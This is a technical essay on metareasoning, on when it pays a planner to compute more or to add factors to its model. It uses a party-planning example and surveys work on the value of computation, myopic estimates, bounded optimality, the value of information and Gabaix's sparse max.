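If the standard deviation σ is 4, there is a 31 percent chance that B is better, and resolving the uncertainty about B is worth about 0.79. If σ is 1, the chance is 2.3 percent and resolving the uncertainty is worth about 0.0085. If the calculation costs 0.1, the planner should do it in the first case and skip it in the second. It breaks even when σ is about 1.7. B's current estimate is the same in both cases, so the difference in value comes entirely from how far the calculation could move that estimate.

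The usual definition of this gain uses the planner's later beliefs to score both the action it now prefers and the one it preferred before. Suppose the host's calculations lower her score for the indoor party from 0.61 to 0.55, while outdoors stays at 0.50. She still prefers indoors, so the gain is zero. Her score fell because her earlier estimate was too high, not because thinking made the party worse. Comparing the new best score with the old one would give a loss of 0.06 here, but *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* shows that the two measures have the same expected value, as long as the planner doesn't expect its estimates to drift in one direction.

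### Stopping when progress is predictable

Few calculations settle a question in one go. Most improve an answer gradually, and the planner has to decide when it is good enough. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, work this out for a calculation whose results approach a perfect answer quickly at first and then more slowly. After t seconds the answer is worth 1 − e^(−kt), where k is the speed of improvement. Delay costs c per second. The planner should stop when another second of improvement is worth no more than another second of delay, which happens at

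t* = ln(k/c) / k

With k at 0.1 and a delay penalty c of 0.04 per second, the planner should stop after 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. Doubling the penalty reduces the best stopping time to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02. If the penalty is 0.1 per second or more, the planner shouldn't start.

The formula is easy to use, and Horvitz and Breese allow 0.01 seconds to apply it. But it assumes that the planner knows how quickly its answers will improve. A planner can often find this out only by thinking, and each result affects what is worth thinking about next.

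### Choosing a sequence of computations

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, describe that situation as a sequential decision problem. The planner's state is the list of results it has obtained so far. At each state it can run one of the available computations or stop. Running one costs c and adds a random result to the list. Stopping pays the expected utility of whichever action looks best by then. A meta-level policy is a rule that gives the choice in every state, and its value is

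E[utility of the chosen action − c · N]

where N is the number of computations the planner runs before stopping.

In one of their examples, option A succeeds half the time. Option B's success rate is equally likely to be one-third or two-thirds, and the planner can simulate B to see which rate is more likely. We can solve this case exactly if a success is worth 1 and each simulation subtracts 0.005 from the payoff. The best policy is to simulate until B's successes and failures differ by two, then choose B if successes lead and A if failures do. This policy runs 3.6 simulations on average and has an expected value of 0.532, compared with 0.5 for choosing immediately.

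The number of simulations the planner will run can't be predicted. Whenever successes and failures are level, its beliefs are the same as at the start, so if the first simulation was worth its cost, the next one is too, however much the planner has already spent. From a level score, there is a 4/9 chance that two more simulations bring it back to level. (Hay and colleagues give 1/3.) About one time in 660, the planner spends more than 0.083, the value of knowing B's true success rate at the start. Hay and colleagues use this possibility to show that a rational planner can spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. They also prove that the average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by c, about 17 here, so an optimal planner is certain to stop eventually.

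They also criticize a popular method Go programs use to choose which moves to simulate, which borrows a rule from research on slot machines. The rule avoids options that look poor, because a gambler who tries a bad machine loses money. But simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, and may be more useful. If the host applied the rule to her party, she would be reluctant to think about the porch if it looked like a bad place to hold it. The rule also gives the program no way to decide when to stop simulating and move.

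### Why myopic estimates stop too early

Solving the sequential problem exactly is usually infeasible, so many programs use a myopic estimate, which values a computation as if the planner would act immediately afterwards. Poh and Horvitz suggest this estimate for choosing refinements, though they admit that the assumption is "typically invalid". Russell and Wefald used it in their Othello program, although they showed that it is "untenable in general".

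*Learning to select computations* illustrates the problem with an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate as a tornado approaches. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits badly costs 20, so she should evacuate any city whose chance of serious damage is above 5 percent. Each city's chance is initially 10 percent, so without further information she would evacuate them all. She can run weather simulations, each of which predicts whether one city will need evacuating.

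With the starting beliefs in that example, one reassuring simulation lowers a city's chance of serious damage from 10 percent to exactly 5 percent. At 5 percent the manager is indifferent between evacuating the city and leaving its people where they are, so a single simulation can't improve her decision and its myopic value is zero. A second reassuring result would lower the chance to 3.3 percent, and she would leave them there. Together, two simulations of the same city are therefore worth 0.285. A manager who trusts myopic estimates will conclude that no simulation of any city is worth running, and will evacuate everyone.

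A myopic planner makes the same mistake in the example with options A and B. It stops after one simulation because a failure following a success would only return the two options to a tie. Its policy is worth 0.523 instead of 0.532.

When deciding whether to stop, a myopic planner can err only by stopping too early. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever a myopic planner would run a computation, the optimal planner would run one too. A myopic decision to stop is safe only if the planner would also stop in every state that further computation could lead to.

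Some factors look worthless to model because a short investigation of them couldn't change the plan, even though a longer one could. A planner that checks each factor only briefly will tend to leave these factors out of its model.

### Estimating between two bounds

When no single refinement seems worth the effort, Poh and Horvitz suggest looking further ahead by considering pairs. But the number of possible sequences grows rapidly with their length, and errors can accumulate. Lin (2015) reports in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* that a planner performed poorly when it predicted the results of several steps of thinking, because each prediction was an approximation based on earlier approximations.

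*Learning to select computations* offers another remedy, Bayesian metalevel policy search (BMPS). If more thinking always improves decisions on average, the benefit of starting a line of thought and continuing sensibly is at least the myopic value of the first step and at most the value of perfect information. Both bounds are much easier to calculate than the exact value. For each city in the tornado example, the myopic value is 0 and the value of knowing the true chance of damage is about 0.66. The value of two simulations, 0.285, lies between them.

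BMPS therefore estimates the value of a computation as

w₁ · (myopic value) + w₂ · (value of perfect information) + w₃ · (value of perfect information about the relevant variables) − w₄ · (cost)

The first three weights add up to 1. The third term is needed because the value of perfect information about everything is too high a bound when a line of thought concerns only a few variables. The fourth weight is at least 1 because a planner that runs this computation will probably run others afterwards. The program finds the weights by trying different values on many simulated problems and keeping those that earn the most reward.

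The first test was to predict which of two outcomes was more likely, with up to 29 computations before answering. When each computation cost 0.1, the myopic estimate matched the true value exactly. When each cost 0.001, the best-fitting formula gave a weight of 0.76 to the value of perfect information and 0.46 to the myopic value. This makes sense because the next computation is likely to be the last when the cost is high, whereas a low cost lets the planner go on and learn nearly everything. BMPS never scored more than 5.19 percent below the optimal policy, and it did 20.3 percent better on average than the myopic method in cases where the optimal policy made more than one observation.

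The next two tests were choosing among two to five options and planning a path through a branching tree of up to 127 states. The scores include a penalty for computation.

| Method | Choosing an option | Planning a path, per step |
|---|---|---|
| BMPS | 0.6535 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered | 0.6559 | 0.368 |
| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Deep neural network | 0.58 | not tested |
| Thinking as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

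The blinkered method, which Hay and colleagues introduced, looks ahead but considers only computations about one option at a time. It does slightly better than BMPS on the simple choice and worse on planning, where one fact can affect several paths. BMPS achieved 99.1 percent of the optimal score of 0.6596 on the simple choice, and 98.4 percent of the optimal score on the trees that were small enough to solve exactly. The most thorough method did worst on both tests. In planning it scored below zero, which is the average score for following a random path without any computation.

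The last test returned to the tornado problem, with 10 or 30 cities and 24 hours to run simulations that took between 15 minutes and 16 hours each. This time, the program's metareasoning counted against the 24 hours. Choosing a simulation took 1 to 3 milliseconds, but the experimenters counted it as 3.6 seconds to be cautious. The program lost time for at most one simulation over the day, and it still made better decisions than one that spread its simulations evenly over the cities.

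These results are encouraging, but the problems are small, and the experimenters listed in advance every computation the program could run. They also didn't count the time spent finding the weights, and spreading simulations evenly is a weak baseline. The time needed to calculate the exact value of perfect information grows exponentially with the number of variables, which is a problem for a planner considering thousands of factors.

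### The regress

One objection to the inclusion rule, which better estimates don't directly address, is that calculating v(f) exactly requires the larger model the rule was meant to avoid. The host would need a probability for every possible value of f and a score for every action in each case.

A second difficulty is that estimating v(f) also takes time, so she should ask whether the estimate is worth making. Answering that question takes time too, so she should ask whether it is worth answering, and so on without end. If she applied the rule strictly, she would never get to planning the party.

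The economist Barton Lipman took up this endless series in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991). His agent is unsure which action is best, which calculation would identify it, and how to choose among calculations. Lipman gave conditions under which all these levels can be combined into a single well-defined problem. This answers the objection that it is incoherent to speak of the best choice after accounting for the time and effort of choosing. But an agent with limited computing ability may be unable to find a solution even when one exists.

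To analyze how hard the search would be, Lin defines each state as a situation in the world combined with the exact internal state of a planning program. At every moment, the agent either runs the program for another step or takes the action it currently recommends. Lin proves that solving this combined problem takes at most polynomially longer than running the planning program to the end. The theorem therefore sets an upper limit on the difficulty, although *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* cites it as proof that optimal metareasoning is harder than optimal reasoning.

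Even so, Lin considers optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical". His proof constructs the combined problem by running the planning program until it halts, so an agent that followed the proof would solve its original problem before deciding whether to think about it. The proof also assumes that the agent knows beforehand what each step of the program will do. Finally, the additional work is large enough that the agent would need to decide how much time to spend on it, which restarts the regress.

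Lin tested myopic estimates on an agent crossing a windy grid of 10,000 squares. In the simplest version, where the agent stays put while it thinks, his method beat every alternative at all the penalties for thinking and acting that he tried. The method gained little in another version, where the wind usually blew the agent away from its goal while it thought. There, thinking for only one to three steps at the start and then moving was near-optimal.

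### Cutting the regress short

Horvitz and Breese stop at the third level. Their planner can solve a problem faster if it first spends time preparing, and it uses a formula to decide how long to prepare. Applying the formula takes a small, fixed amount of time, so there is no need for a fourth level to reduce it.

Suppose a program needs an answer 90 percent as good as a perfect one. Without preparation, it solves at a speed of k = 0.1 and takes 23 seconds. If each second of preparation adds 0.05 to k, the program should prepare for 4.8 seconds and solve for 6.8, for a total of 11.6 seconds. (The formula that Horvitz and Breese print for this case doesn't follow from the condition they derive it from. It gives 5.1 seconds of preparation, though the total hardly changes.) If each second of preparation adds less than about 0.0043, the program shouldn't prepare at all.

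The formula takes k and the effect of preparation as inputs, so this solution works only if someone has already measured them. The other replies to the regress also rely on work done beforehand.

One reply is that a planner can learn the estimates from experience. It can judge whether f is worth modelling without building the full model that includes f. In the example with A and B, it needed only the gap between the options and a rough idea of how far the calculation could move B's estimate. A host who has planned many parties knows roughly how much ten minutes' thought tends to change her scores, even if she can't predict the direction. A program could gain the same knowledge by collecting statistics on how models change, as Poh and Horvitz propose.

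Rough estimates are often good enough, because a wrong choice about whether to run a calculation loses least when the two options are nearly equal in value. Suppose the planner thinks B's standard deviation is 1 when it is really 2. It skips a calculation that would have gained 0.167, minus 0.1 for the computation, so it loses 0.067. If the standard deviation is really 4, it loses 0.69. The largest losses therefore come from factors the planner badly underrates, and experience is least likely to correct those estimates. A planner that always leaves out wind never learns how often wind would have changed its plan. It could check by modeling a few rejected factors at random, but that would also take computation.

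Another reply is to compile fixed rules in advance. The host might decide that for fewer than twenty guests she will check the forecast and then stop thinking. The rule takes almost no effort to apply, and she has to work it out only once for all her parties. BMPS does this with its weights, and language models trained to ration their own reasoning do something similar. But a rule suits the conditions it was made for. If the host buys a tent or invites the mayor, her rule may be a bad one, and noticing that takes the kind of thought the rule was meant to save.

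Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, which judges whole programs, is the most general reply. For a machine M and a class of environments E, the bounded-optimal program is

l* = argmax_l V(l, M, E)

where l runs over all the programs that fit on the machine, and V is the average utility that a program achieves there, with every delay and wasted calculation included. The winning program might estimate the value of its computations, or follow fixed rules, or mix the two. It doesn't have to justify its metareasoning with more metareasoning, because if another level would have helped on average, a program with that level would have won.

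This ends the regress for the agent, which only has to run the program, but a designer still has to find that program. Searching through every program that fits on a machine is impractical except in toy cases, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do at least as well as the best program on the original machine for all sufficiently hard problems. This is easier to prove, but if the constant factor were a thousand, the guarantee would be of little use when a patient is waiting for a ventilator.

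Bounded optimality also changes what the inclusion rule requires. A bounded-optimal program can leave out a factor that was worth modelling on a particular occasion, if the procedure that left it out does best over the whole class of environments E. So one bad omission doesn't show that a planner is badly designed. However, this standard depends on the designer describing E accurately. If the designer expects small family parties and the program has to plan a wedding, its optimality doesn't guarantee that it will plan the wedding well.

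Of these replies, planners can use only learned estimates and compiled rules, which work best for recurring decisions and help much less with decisions a planner faces only once.

### Factors that nobody has thought of

All these methods start from a list of possibilities. Hay and colleagues give their planner a set of computations, and BMPS has an exact model of what each computation might return. Poh and Horvitz can value the porch because somebody has already thought of it. If the host has never heard of renting a tent, she can't put a distribution on how good a party in a tent would be, so v(f) is undefined for her rather than zero or small.

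Her upper bounds also fail, because the value of perfect information limits only what she can gain by learning about the variables in her model, not what she can gain from a new option. Suppose she is certain that it will rain and that her only options are indoors and outdoors. Perfect information about the weather is worth nothing to her, since she already has it, so under her model she has no reason to keep thinking. But if a party in a tent would score 0.9 in the rain, thinking of the tent would improve on her indoor party by 0.23.

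The host can still estimate the value of searching for new ideas without knowing what she will find. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* points out that a chess player can think harder about a promising move or look for moves she hasn't considered, and the second is a computation too. If one in ten of the host's half-hour searches for new ideas has improved a party by 0.1, the next is worth about 0.01, or $10. It would take $15 of her time, so on that record she should stop. Planners can also discover factors without trying to, as people seem to do when they add to a model while running it in their heads.

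That estimate counts only the ideas that earlier searches found, so if she has missed a tent every time, it understates how useful searching is. It is also an average over past parties, and a planner in an unfamiliar situation, where it is most likely to be missing something, has no such record. The estimate also doesn't show her where to look. Nobody has found a general way for a planner to estimate how much it is losing from factors it hasn't thought of, so even when every factor on its list fails the test, it can't be sure that it should stop.

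## Choosing among factors that interact

Even when every relevant factor is on the planner's list, the inclusion rule can give wrong answers if the planner scores the factors one at a time. Suppose someone has tossed two fair coins out of sight, and you win 1 unit if you guess correctly whether they match. You can look at either coin for 0.1. Without looking, you win half the time. Looking at just one coin is worth nothing, because the other is still equally likely to match it or not. Looking at both lets you win every time, so the pair is worth 0.5. A planner that scores each coin separately looks at neither and expects 0.5, while one that scores the pair pays 0.2 to look at both and ends up with 0.8.

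Both coins pass the diagram test, since an arrow runs from each of them to the payoff. The error comes from calculating v(f) with the rest of the model held fixed. To avoid it, a planner has to apply the rule to groups as well. A group of factors F is worth adding if

S · v(F) > c(F)

where v(F) is the gain from adding the whole group and c(F) is the cost of adding it. Costs can interact too. One call to the weather service might give the host the temperature, wind and humidity for a single fee, while each extra factor makes her model slower to solve.

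### Complements and substitutes

Two factors are complements if each is worth more once the planner has the other, and substitutes if each is worth less. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, give a weather example of each. Temperature and dew point are each only somewhat correlated with rain, but rain is likely when the two are close, so those readings are complements. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, because a commuter learns much of the same information from either one.

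Complements also cause problems when different people hold the information. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), two experts each see one signal with the same structure as the coins. Someone who hears only the experts' estimates learns nothing, although the two signals together settle the question.

A factor that is worth nothing alone can raise the value of another factor but can't lower it. Adding the worthless factor by itself leaves the planner no better off. By Good's theorem, the planner does at least as well with both factors as with the second alone. So the second factor adds at least as much after the first as it would by itself. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *All Substitution Is Local*, prove this geometrically and conclude that one source can reduce the value of another only if it could change the planner's action on its own.

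In one of their examples, a planner chooses among three actions in a world with three possible states, and it can consult two sources of information. Alone, the first source can't change the planner's choice, and the second is worth 0.068. After the first source has been consulted, the second is worth 0.085, because the first can make one state unlikely and leave the planner unsure which of the other two is true, which the second helps to settle. With different starting beliefs, both sources help the planner choose between the same two actions. Each is worth 2.5 alone, but the pair is worth only 2.59.

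The extreme case of substitutes is two copies of the same forecast. When the chance of rain is 0.4, hearing the 80 percent forecaster is worth 0.153 to the host. Once she has heard him, a newspaper that prints his forecast adds nothing, so scoring the two separately would count the 0.153 twice. A second forecaster who is just as accurate and makes independent errors adds only 0.0016. He changes her plan only if he predicts rain after the first has predicted sun, which puts the chance of rain back at 0.4, where being indoors is better by only 0.01.

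### Greedy selection

A planner can avoid double counting by choosing greedily. It adds the factor with the highest value, recalculates the value of each remaining factor given the new model, and repeats. With 20 candidates, this takes at most 210 evaluations, compared with a little over a million for checking every subset.

Greedy selection works well if factors have diminishing returns, a condition that mathematicians call submodularity. It requires that

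v(A ∪ {f}) − v(A) ≥ v(B ∪ {f}) − v(B)

whenever the set A is part of the larger set B. In words, a factor never adds more to a larger model than to a smaller one contained in it.

Suppose the planner has room for k factors. Adding the best k would close the whole gap between its current value and the highest value it could reach. Under diminishing returns, at least one of them would close at least 1/k of that gap by itself, so the greedy choice does too. Because the same holds for the remaining gap at each step, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap is left after k choices, which is always below 1/e, or about 37 percent. Greedy selection therefore gets at least 63 percent of the best possible value. Chen and Waggoner show that efficient methods with the same guarantee exist for information when the planner has a budget instead of a fixed number of places.

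Diminishing returns also make it safe to stop. If no remaining factor is worth its cost alone, no group of them is either, because a group can't add more than the sum of what its members would add separately. (This assumes that the members don't share costs.)

The value of information often violates the condition, as it does with the host's forecasters. The first is worth 0.153 and the second adds only 0.0016, but a third, equally accurate and independent, adds 0.049. If the first two disagree, the host is back where she started, and the third breaks the tie. Suppose each call costs $5 and the party is still worth $1,000. A greedy host stops after the first call because the second forecast is worth only $1.60, although the next two calls together would have brought her $50.50 for $10. This is the same myopic mistake as in the tornado example, where no single simulation seemed worth running.

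Chen and Waggoner prove that without diminishing returns, no method can guarantee any fraction of the best possible value unless it evaluates an exponential number of sets of signals. This holds even if each signal is an independent toss of a fair coin. Suppose 20 coins are on a table and the bet is on whether ten particular coins show an even number of heads. The planner doesn't know which ten matter, and it can only evaluate models with up to ten coins. One of the 184,756 sets of ten coins is worth 0.5 and every other set it can evaluate is worth nothing, so including some of the right coins gives no sign of progress. If the planner could evaluate all 20 coins together, it could find the ten by dropping one coin at a time, but that requires the large model it was meant to avoid.

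Few real decisions are likely to be that bad, but a planner that scores factors one at a time will tend to leave out complements, so its model may be narrower than the inclusion rule recommends. Checking pairs too is only a partial remedy. Gabaix's 10,000 factors form nearly 50 million pairs, and a planner that checked them all could still miss three factors that are valuable only together.

### Why a little information can be worth nothing

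Planners also choose how closely to look at a factor. In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that under fairly ordinary conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. If more information is eventually useful, it must therefore have increasing returns over some range, so the first few minutes spent on a factor may be worth less than later ones.

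When the chance of rain is 0.8, any forecast that is right between 50 and 86 percent of the time is worthless to the host, including the 80 percent forecast. Above 86 percent, the value rises steadily to 0.086, or $86, for a perfect forecast.

Suppose she can buy accuracy at a fixed price per percentage point above 50. She should buy all 50 points if each costs less than $1.72, and none if each costs more. At $1.50 a point, the perfect forecast costs $75 and gains her $11 net, while an 86 percent forecast costs $54 and gains her nothing. A small change in price can therefore determine whether she leaves a factor out of her model or knows it exactly.

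The result also holds with more than two options. Suppose the host is guessing how many guests will come, and her loss is the square of her error. The fraction of the expected loss that a clue removes is the square of its correlation with the true number, so a clue with a correlation of 0.1 removes 1 percent. Increasing the correlation from 0.9 to 1 removes a further 19 percent of the loss she would expect without a clue. A weak clue changes her guess only slightly, and slightly changing a guess that was already the best available gains very little.

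Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, explain that the original theorem assumes finitely many possible states and signals, with signal probabilities that change smoothly as information increases from zero. It also assumes that the planner's best action changes continuously, starting from a single action that it would take whatever the signal. They extend the theorem to infinitely many states and signals, and give cases where it fails. One is a planner that starts out indifferent between two actions, since even a slight hint can be useful to it. Another is a source that provides more information by raising the chance of revealing the whole truth. If a friend has a 1 percent chance of knowing tomorrow's weather exactly and otherwise says nothing, her help is worth 1 percent of a perfect forecast.

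Percentage points of accuracy are an arbitrary measure, but Chade and Schlee show that changing the units doesn't help, because the planner's net benefit still has the same dip before it rises. Counting independent observations avoids the zero marginal value at the start in several well-known models, but they construct a decision in which each further observation is worth more than the last. They conclude that the sufficient conditions are strong, but that increasing returns of some kind are hard to rule out in any general model. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* traces the zero to how the information arrives, with a condition that doesn't depend on the planner's preferences.

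Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, gets the opposite result by letting the planner choose the kind of information. He measures the quantity of information by, for example, the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for a fair coin toss. If the planner always gets the most useful information of a given quantity, the first unit has positive value and each further unit is worth no more than the one before. The first unit is almost always worthless if an adversary picks the least useful kind instead.

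The host's forecasts show how much the kind of information matters. At a 0.8 chance of rain, the 80 percent forecast contains about 0.18 bits and is worth nothing. A source that gives the exact weather a quarter of the time and no information otherwise also contains about 0.18 bits, but is worth $21.50. The host can only use the forecasts on offer, so she will add the weather to her model all at once rather than gradually.

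### The sparse max

Jumps and subsets make scope hard to calculate, and Gabaix designed his sparse max to avoid both. It is a version of ordinary maximization for a planner that attends to only some of the factors. Each factor x_i has a default value, the value that the planner uses without thinking about it. This is usually the factor's average, although Gabaix (2014), in *Online Appendix for "A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality"*, also allows for rounded numbers, such as $4 for a price that averages $4.10. The planner then gives each factor an attention weight m_i between 0 and 1, and perceives the factor as

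m_i · (true value) + (1 − m_i) · (default value)

A weight of 0 leaves the factor out of the model, and a weight of 1 includes it fully. With a weight in between, the planner moves the factor part of the way from its default value to its true value.

The method has two steps. In the first, the planner chooses its weights by comparing the loss from inattention with the price of attention, using a simplified version of its problem. In the second, it takes the action that would be best if its perceptions were correct, using its exact utility function. Gabaix (2017), in *Behavioral Inattention*, gives the weight as

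m_i = A(σ_i² · a_i² · |u_aa| / κ)

where σ_i is the typical size of the factor's deviation from its default, a_i is how far the best action moves per unit of the factor, u_aa measures how sharply utility falls as the action departs from the best one, and κ is the price of attention. A planner thus attends more to factors that vary a lot, that should move its action a lot, and that are expensive to get wrong.

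The function A depends on how the penalty for attention grows with attention. Let z be the quantity in the brackets. If any attention at all incurs a fixed penalty κ, the weight is 1 when z is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. With a linear penalty, κ · m_i, the weight is 0 when z is 1 or less and 1 − 1/z above that. With a quadratic penalty, the weight is z/(2 + z), which never reaches zero, so the planner gives a little attention to everything.

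Suppose the host usually buys 60 bottles of drink. She should buy two more for each guest above the usual number, one more for each degree above normal, and a tenth of a bottle more for each extra percentage point of humidity. Her loss is half the square of her error in bottles, and κ is 10.

| Factor | Bottles per unit | Typical deviation | z | Weight, linear cost | Weight, fixed fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
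| Guests | 2 | 5 | 10 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Temperature | 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Humidity | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

One day she has six extra guests, and it is five degrees warmer and 20 points more humid than usual. The ideal order is 60 + 12 + 5 + 2 = 79 bottles. With a linear penalty on attention, she perceives 5.4 extra guests and 1.9 extra degrees and ignores the humidity, so she orders about 73. With a fixed penalty, she counts the guests exactly, ignores the weather and orders 72. She runs short either way. Over many parties, however, her total loss from errors and attention averages 16.9 with the linear penalty, compared with 30 for full attention and 58.5 for none.

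As a rough calibration, Gabaix suggests that people look for information that accounts for at least 10 percent of the variance in a decision. Guests account for 85 percent of the variance in the host's ideal order and temperature for 14 percent, so both would meet that threshold. Humidity would not, because it accounts for less than 1 percent.

Gabaix rejects the fixed fee even though it seems a more natural description of looking something up. If a consumer can pay a fee to examine each of n prices, he has 2^n possible sets to choose from, and finding the best one is intractable in general. A fixed fee also makes behaviour change abruptly and rules out partial attention. With linear costs, the problem is shaped like a smooth bowl, and a computer can easily find the lowest point. Among the costs he considers, only the linear one both leaves factors out completely and lets them enter gradually.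 These are reasons of convenience, however. If the host has to telephone someone to learn the humidity, she must either make the whole call or go without the information.

### What the sparse max leaves out

The method is easy to use because, in its first step, the planner approximates its utility near the default values and treats the factors as uncorrelated. The method therefore mostly avoids the problem of interactions between factors by assuming there are none.

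If we score a head as 1 and a tail as −1, the coins match when the product of their scores is 1. The default for each coin is its average, 0. If we hold one coin at 0, the product is 0 whatever the other coin shows. So the sparse max gives both coins zero weight under any positive penalty on attention, and misses the 0.5 gained by attending to both.

A similar error can happen with a single factor. At ordinary wind speeds, a bit more wind doesn't change where the host should hold the party, so the method gives wind no weight, even though a gale would ruin an outdoor party.

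Correlation between factors also matters. Suppose two factors each have a z of 0.8, push the action in the same direction and always move together. The sparse max ignores both, but together they act like one factor with twice the effect. Their combined z is therefore 3.2, enough to get some attention even if attending to them took twice the effort. Gabaix describes dropping the correlations as optional and says that a computer can easily keep them in. He leaves them out partly because people seem to ignore them too. For example, a shopper whose wage has gone up may not infer that salmon has become more expensive.

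Gabaix also uses the model to explain why employees want a payroll tax to fall on the employer. In standard theory, how the tax is split between them makes no difference, because wages adjust until only the total matters. But the employee's share reduces his pay directly, while the employer's share reaches him only through a later change in wages, and Gabaix's planner can notice the first effect and miss the second. Wrong defaults create a further problem, because every factor the planner ignores stays at its default. Gabaix admits that a satisfactory theory of where defaults come from would be a deep and difficult project, and leaves it for later.

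### Paying for precision

Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention, set out in the late 1990s and 2000s, penalizes precision instead of the number of factors. The planner can choose any signal about the world, but incurs a penalty of λ for each unit of uncertainty, measured by entropy, that the signal removes on average.

If the host's three factors are independent and normally distributed, her best signal is a noisy reading of the ideal order, which already combines guests, temperature and humidity. At λ = 10 per natural unit of information (about 1.44 bits), she responds on average to 91 percent of the deviation in each factor. The sparse max gave guests, temperature and humidity weights of 0.90, 0.375 and 0.

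Rational inattention is therefore better at explaining how carefully a planner looks than what the planner includes in its model. Someone has to measure the humidity and work out its effect before the host can be given a combined reading, and the theory doesn't account for that work. Gabaix's own objection is that the calculations are intractable in most cases, even ordinary ones like a consumer choosing what to buy.

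The theory can still leave whole options out. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that when a planner chooses among separate options, its probability of choosing option a in state x is

P(a) · exp(u(a, x)/λ) / Σ_b P(b) · exp(u(b, x)/λ)

where P(a) is the overall probability of choosing a, before the planner learns anything. If P(a) is zero, the planner never chooses a in any state. In 2019 Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and John Leahy worked out when this happens. They call the options with positive probability the consideration set. An option outside the set deserves a place only if

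Σ_x p(x) · exp(u(a, x)/λ) / Σ_b P(b) · exp(u(b, x)/λ) > 1

The sum in the denominator covers the options already in the set. An option that is poor on average can still pass if it does much better than the others in some state and it is easy enough to find out about that state.

With a 0.8 chance of rain, the host considers an outdoor party only if information costs less than about $194 a bit. At $139 a bit, her best policy is to hold the party outdoors on 49 percent of sunny days and 0.4 percent of rainy ones. Above $194, she gathers no information about the weather and always holds the party indoors, although outdoors would be better one day in five. A perfect forecast would be worth only about $119 per bit. The $194 threshold is higher because the first small amount of well-chosen information is worth the most per bit, as in Whitmeyer's result.

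To apply this test, the planner needs to know how good the option would be in every state. The planner knows about any option outside the consideration set and has reason to ignore it, whereas the host had never heard of the tent.

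## How scope changes with stakes, computing power and options

So far the host has chosen what to model under fixed conditions. But a party may matter more, thinking may get faster, or she may find new places to hold it. In one special case, it is easy to work out how her scope should change.

In that case, each factor has a fixed cost and is worth the same whatever else is in the model. The net gain from modelling a set of factors F is then a sum with one term per factor:

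S · v(F) − c(F) = Σ (S · v_i − c_i)

The planner does best by including every factor whose term is positive, which means every factor with

S > c_i / v_i

Each factor therefore has its own threshold, which is its cost divided by its value per unit of stakes. The planner includes a factor once the stakes pass its threshold and keeps it as they rise further, because a term that is positive at one level of stakes is also positive at every higher level. Only the ratio of stakes to costs matters, so halving every cost has the same effect as doubling the stakes.

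Factors can be statistically independent without meeting this condition. The two coins in the matching bet are independent, yet knowing one is useless without knowing the other. The host's drinks order does meet the condition. Her loss is half the square of her error in bottles, so learning the exact number of guests, temperature and humidity reduces her loss by an average of 50, 8 and 0.5 respectively, whichever of the others she knows. If each takes 10 units of effort to learn, the stakes must exceed 0.2, 1.25 and 20 respectively to justify that effort. At her present stakes of 1, she should count only the guests. If errors mattered twice as much, she should also check the temperature, but she should check humidity only if they mattered more than 20 times as much.

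### Thresholds for the party

The same division works for the refinements that Poh and Horvitz describe, with the corrected values and ten minutes of the host's time still valued at $5. The stakes are again the difference in dollar value between a garden party in the rain and one in the sun.

| What the host does | Value per unit of stakes | Worth $5 when the stakes exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the weather exactly | 0.258 | $19 |
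| Sharpens the chance of rain | 0.0227 | $220 |
| Sharpens her preferences | 0.0044 | $1,125 |
| Adds the porch | 0.0011 | $4,370 |
| Splits rain into drizzle and downpour | 0.0008 | $6,000 |

For a $10,000 wedding, each of the five refinements is worth ten minutes. Each row evaluates its refinement as if it were the only one available.

Mistakes about value cause mistakes in the thresholds. With the published value for splitting rain, the host would start splitting it at $17 instead of $6,000.

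Some refinements also stay useful after the party is over. If the host throws ten similar parties and her tastes don't change, she has to work out her preferences in more detail only once, so the threshold falls from $1,125 to $112.50 per party. Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, proves more generally that multiplying all utilities by a number greater than 1, or repeating the decision, makes every kind of information at least as valuable, whatever the planner believes at the start. Repetition helps only if the information stays true, so it doesn't add value to a weather forecast that applies to a single party.

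### How fast scope grows

The stakes limit how many factors are worth modelling. The host expects a score of 0.61 from her simple model, and the best possible party scores 1, so modelling all the factors can't add more than 0.39. At stakes of $1,000, that is worth $390, enough for at most 78 factors at $5 each. The limit holds even if the factors interact, because a planner shouldn't pay more for a set of factors than the whole set is worth. The stakes would have to be at least $128,000 for all 10,000 of Gabaix's factors to be worth modelling at that price.

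Below the ceiling, how fast the scope grows depends on how quickly value falls from each factor to the next best. Let R be the top factor's value at the current stakes divided by its cost, and assume all factors cost the same. If the nth factor is worth 1/n² as much as the first, the planner includes about √R factors. If each factor is worth half as much as the one before, it includes about log₂ R.

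The computation a factor requires may also rise with its rank. A program that checks every combination of two-valued factors doubles its work with each factor it adds. If value falls as 1/n² and the nth factor takes 2^(n−1) times as much computation as the first, the program includes the factors for which n² · 2^(n−1) < R.

| Value of the nth factor | Cost of the nth factor | Factors when R = 100 | Factors when R = 10,000 |
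|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/n² | Constant | about 10 | about 100 |
| Halves each time | Constant | 7 | 14 |
| Falls as 1/n² | Doubles each time | 3 | 8 |

These patterns are illustrations, not measurements of real decisions. Depending on the pattern, the same hundredfold increase could multiply scope by ten or add only five factors.

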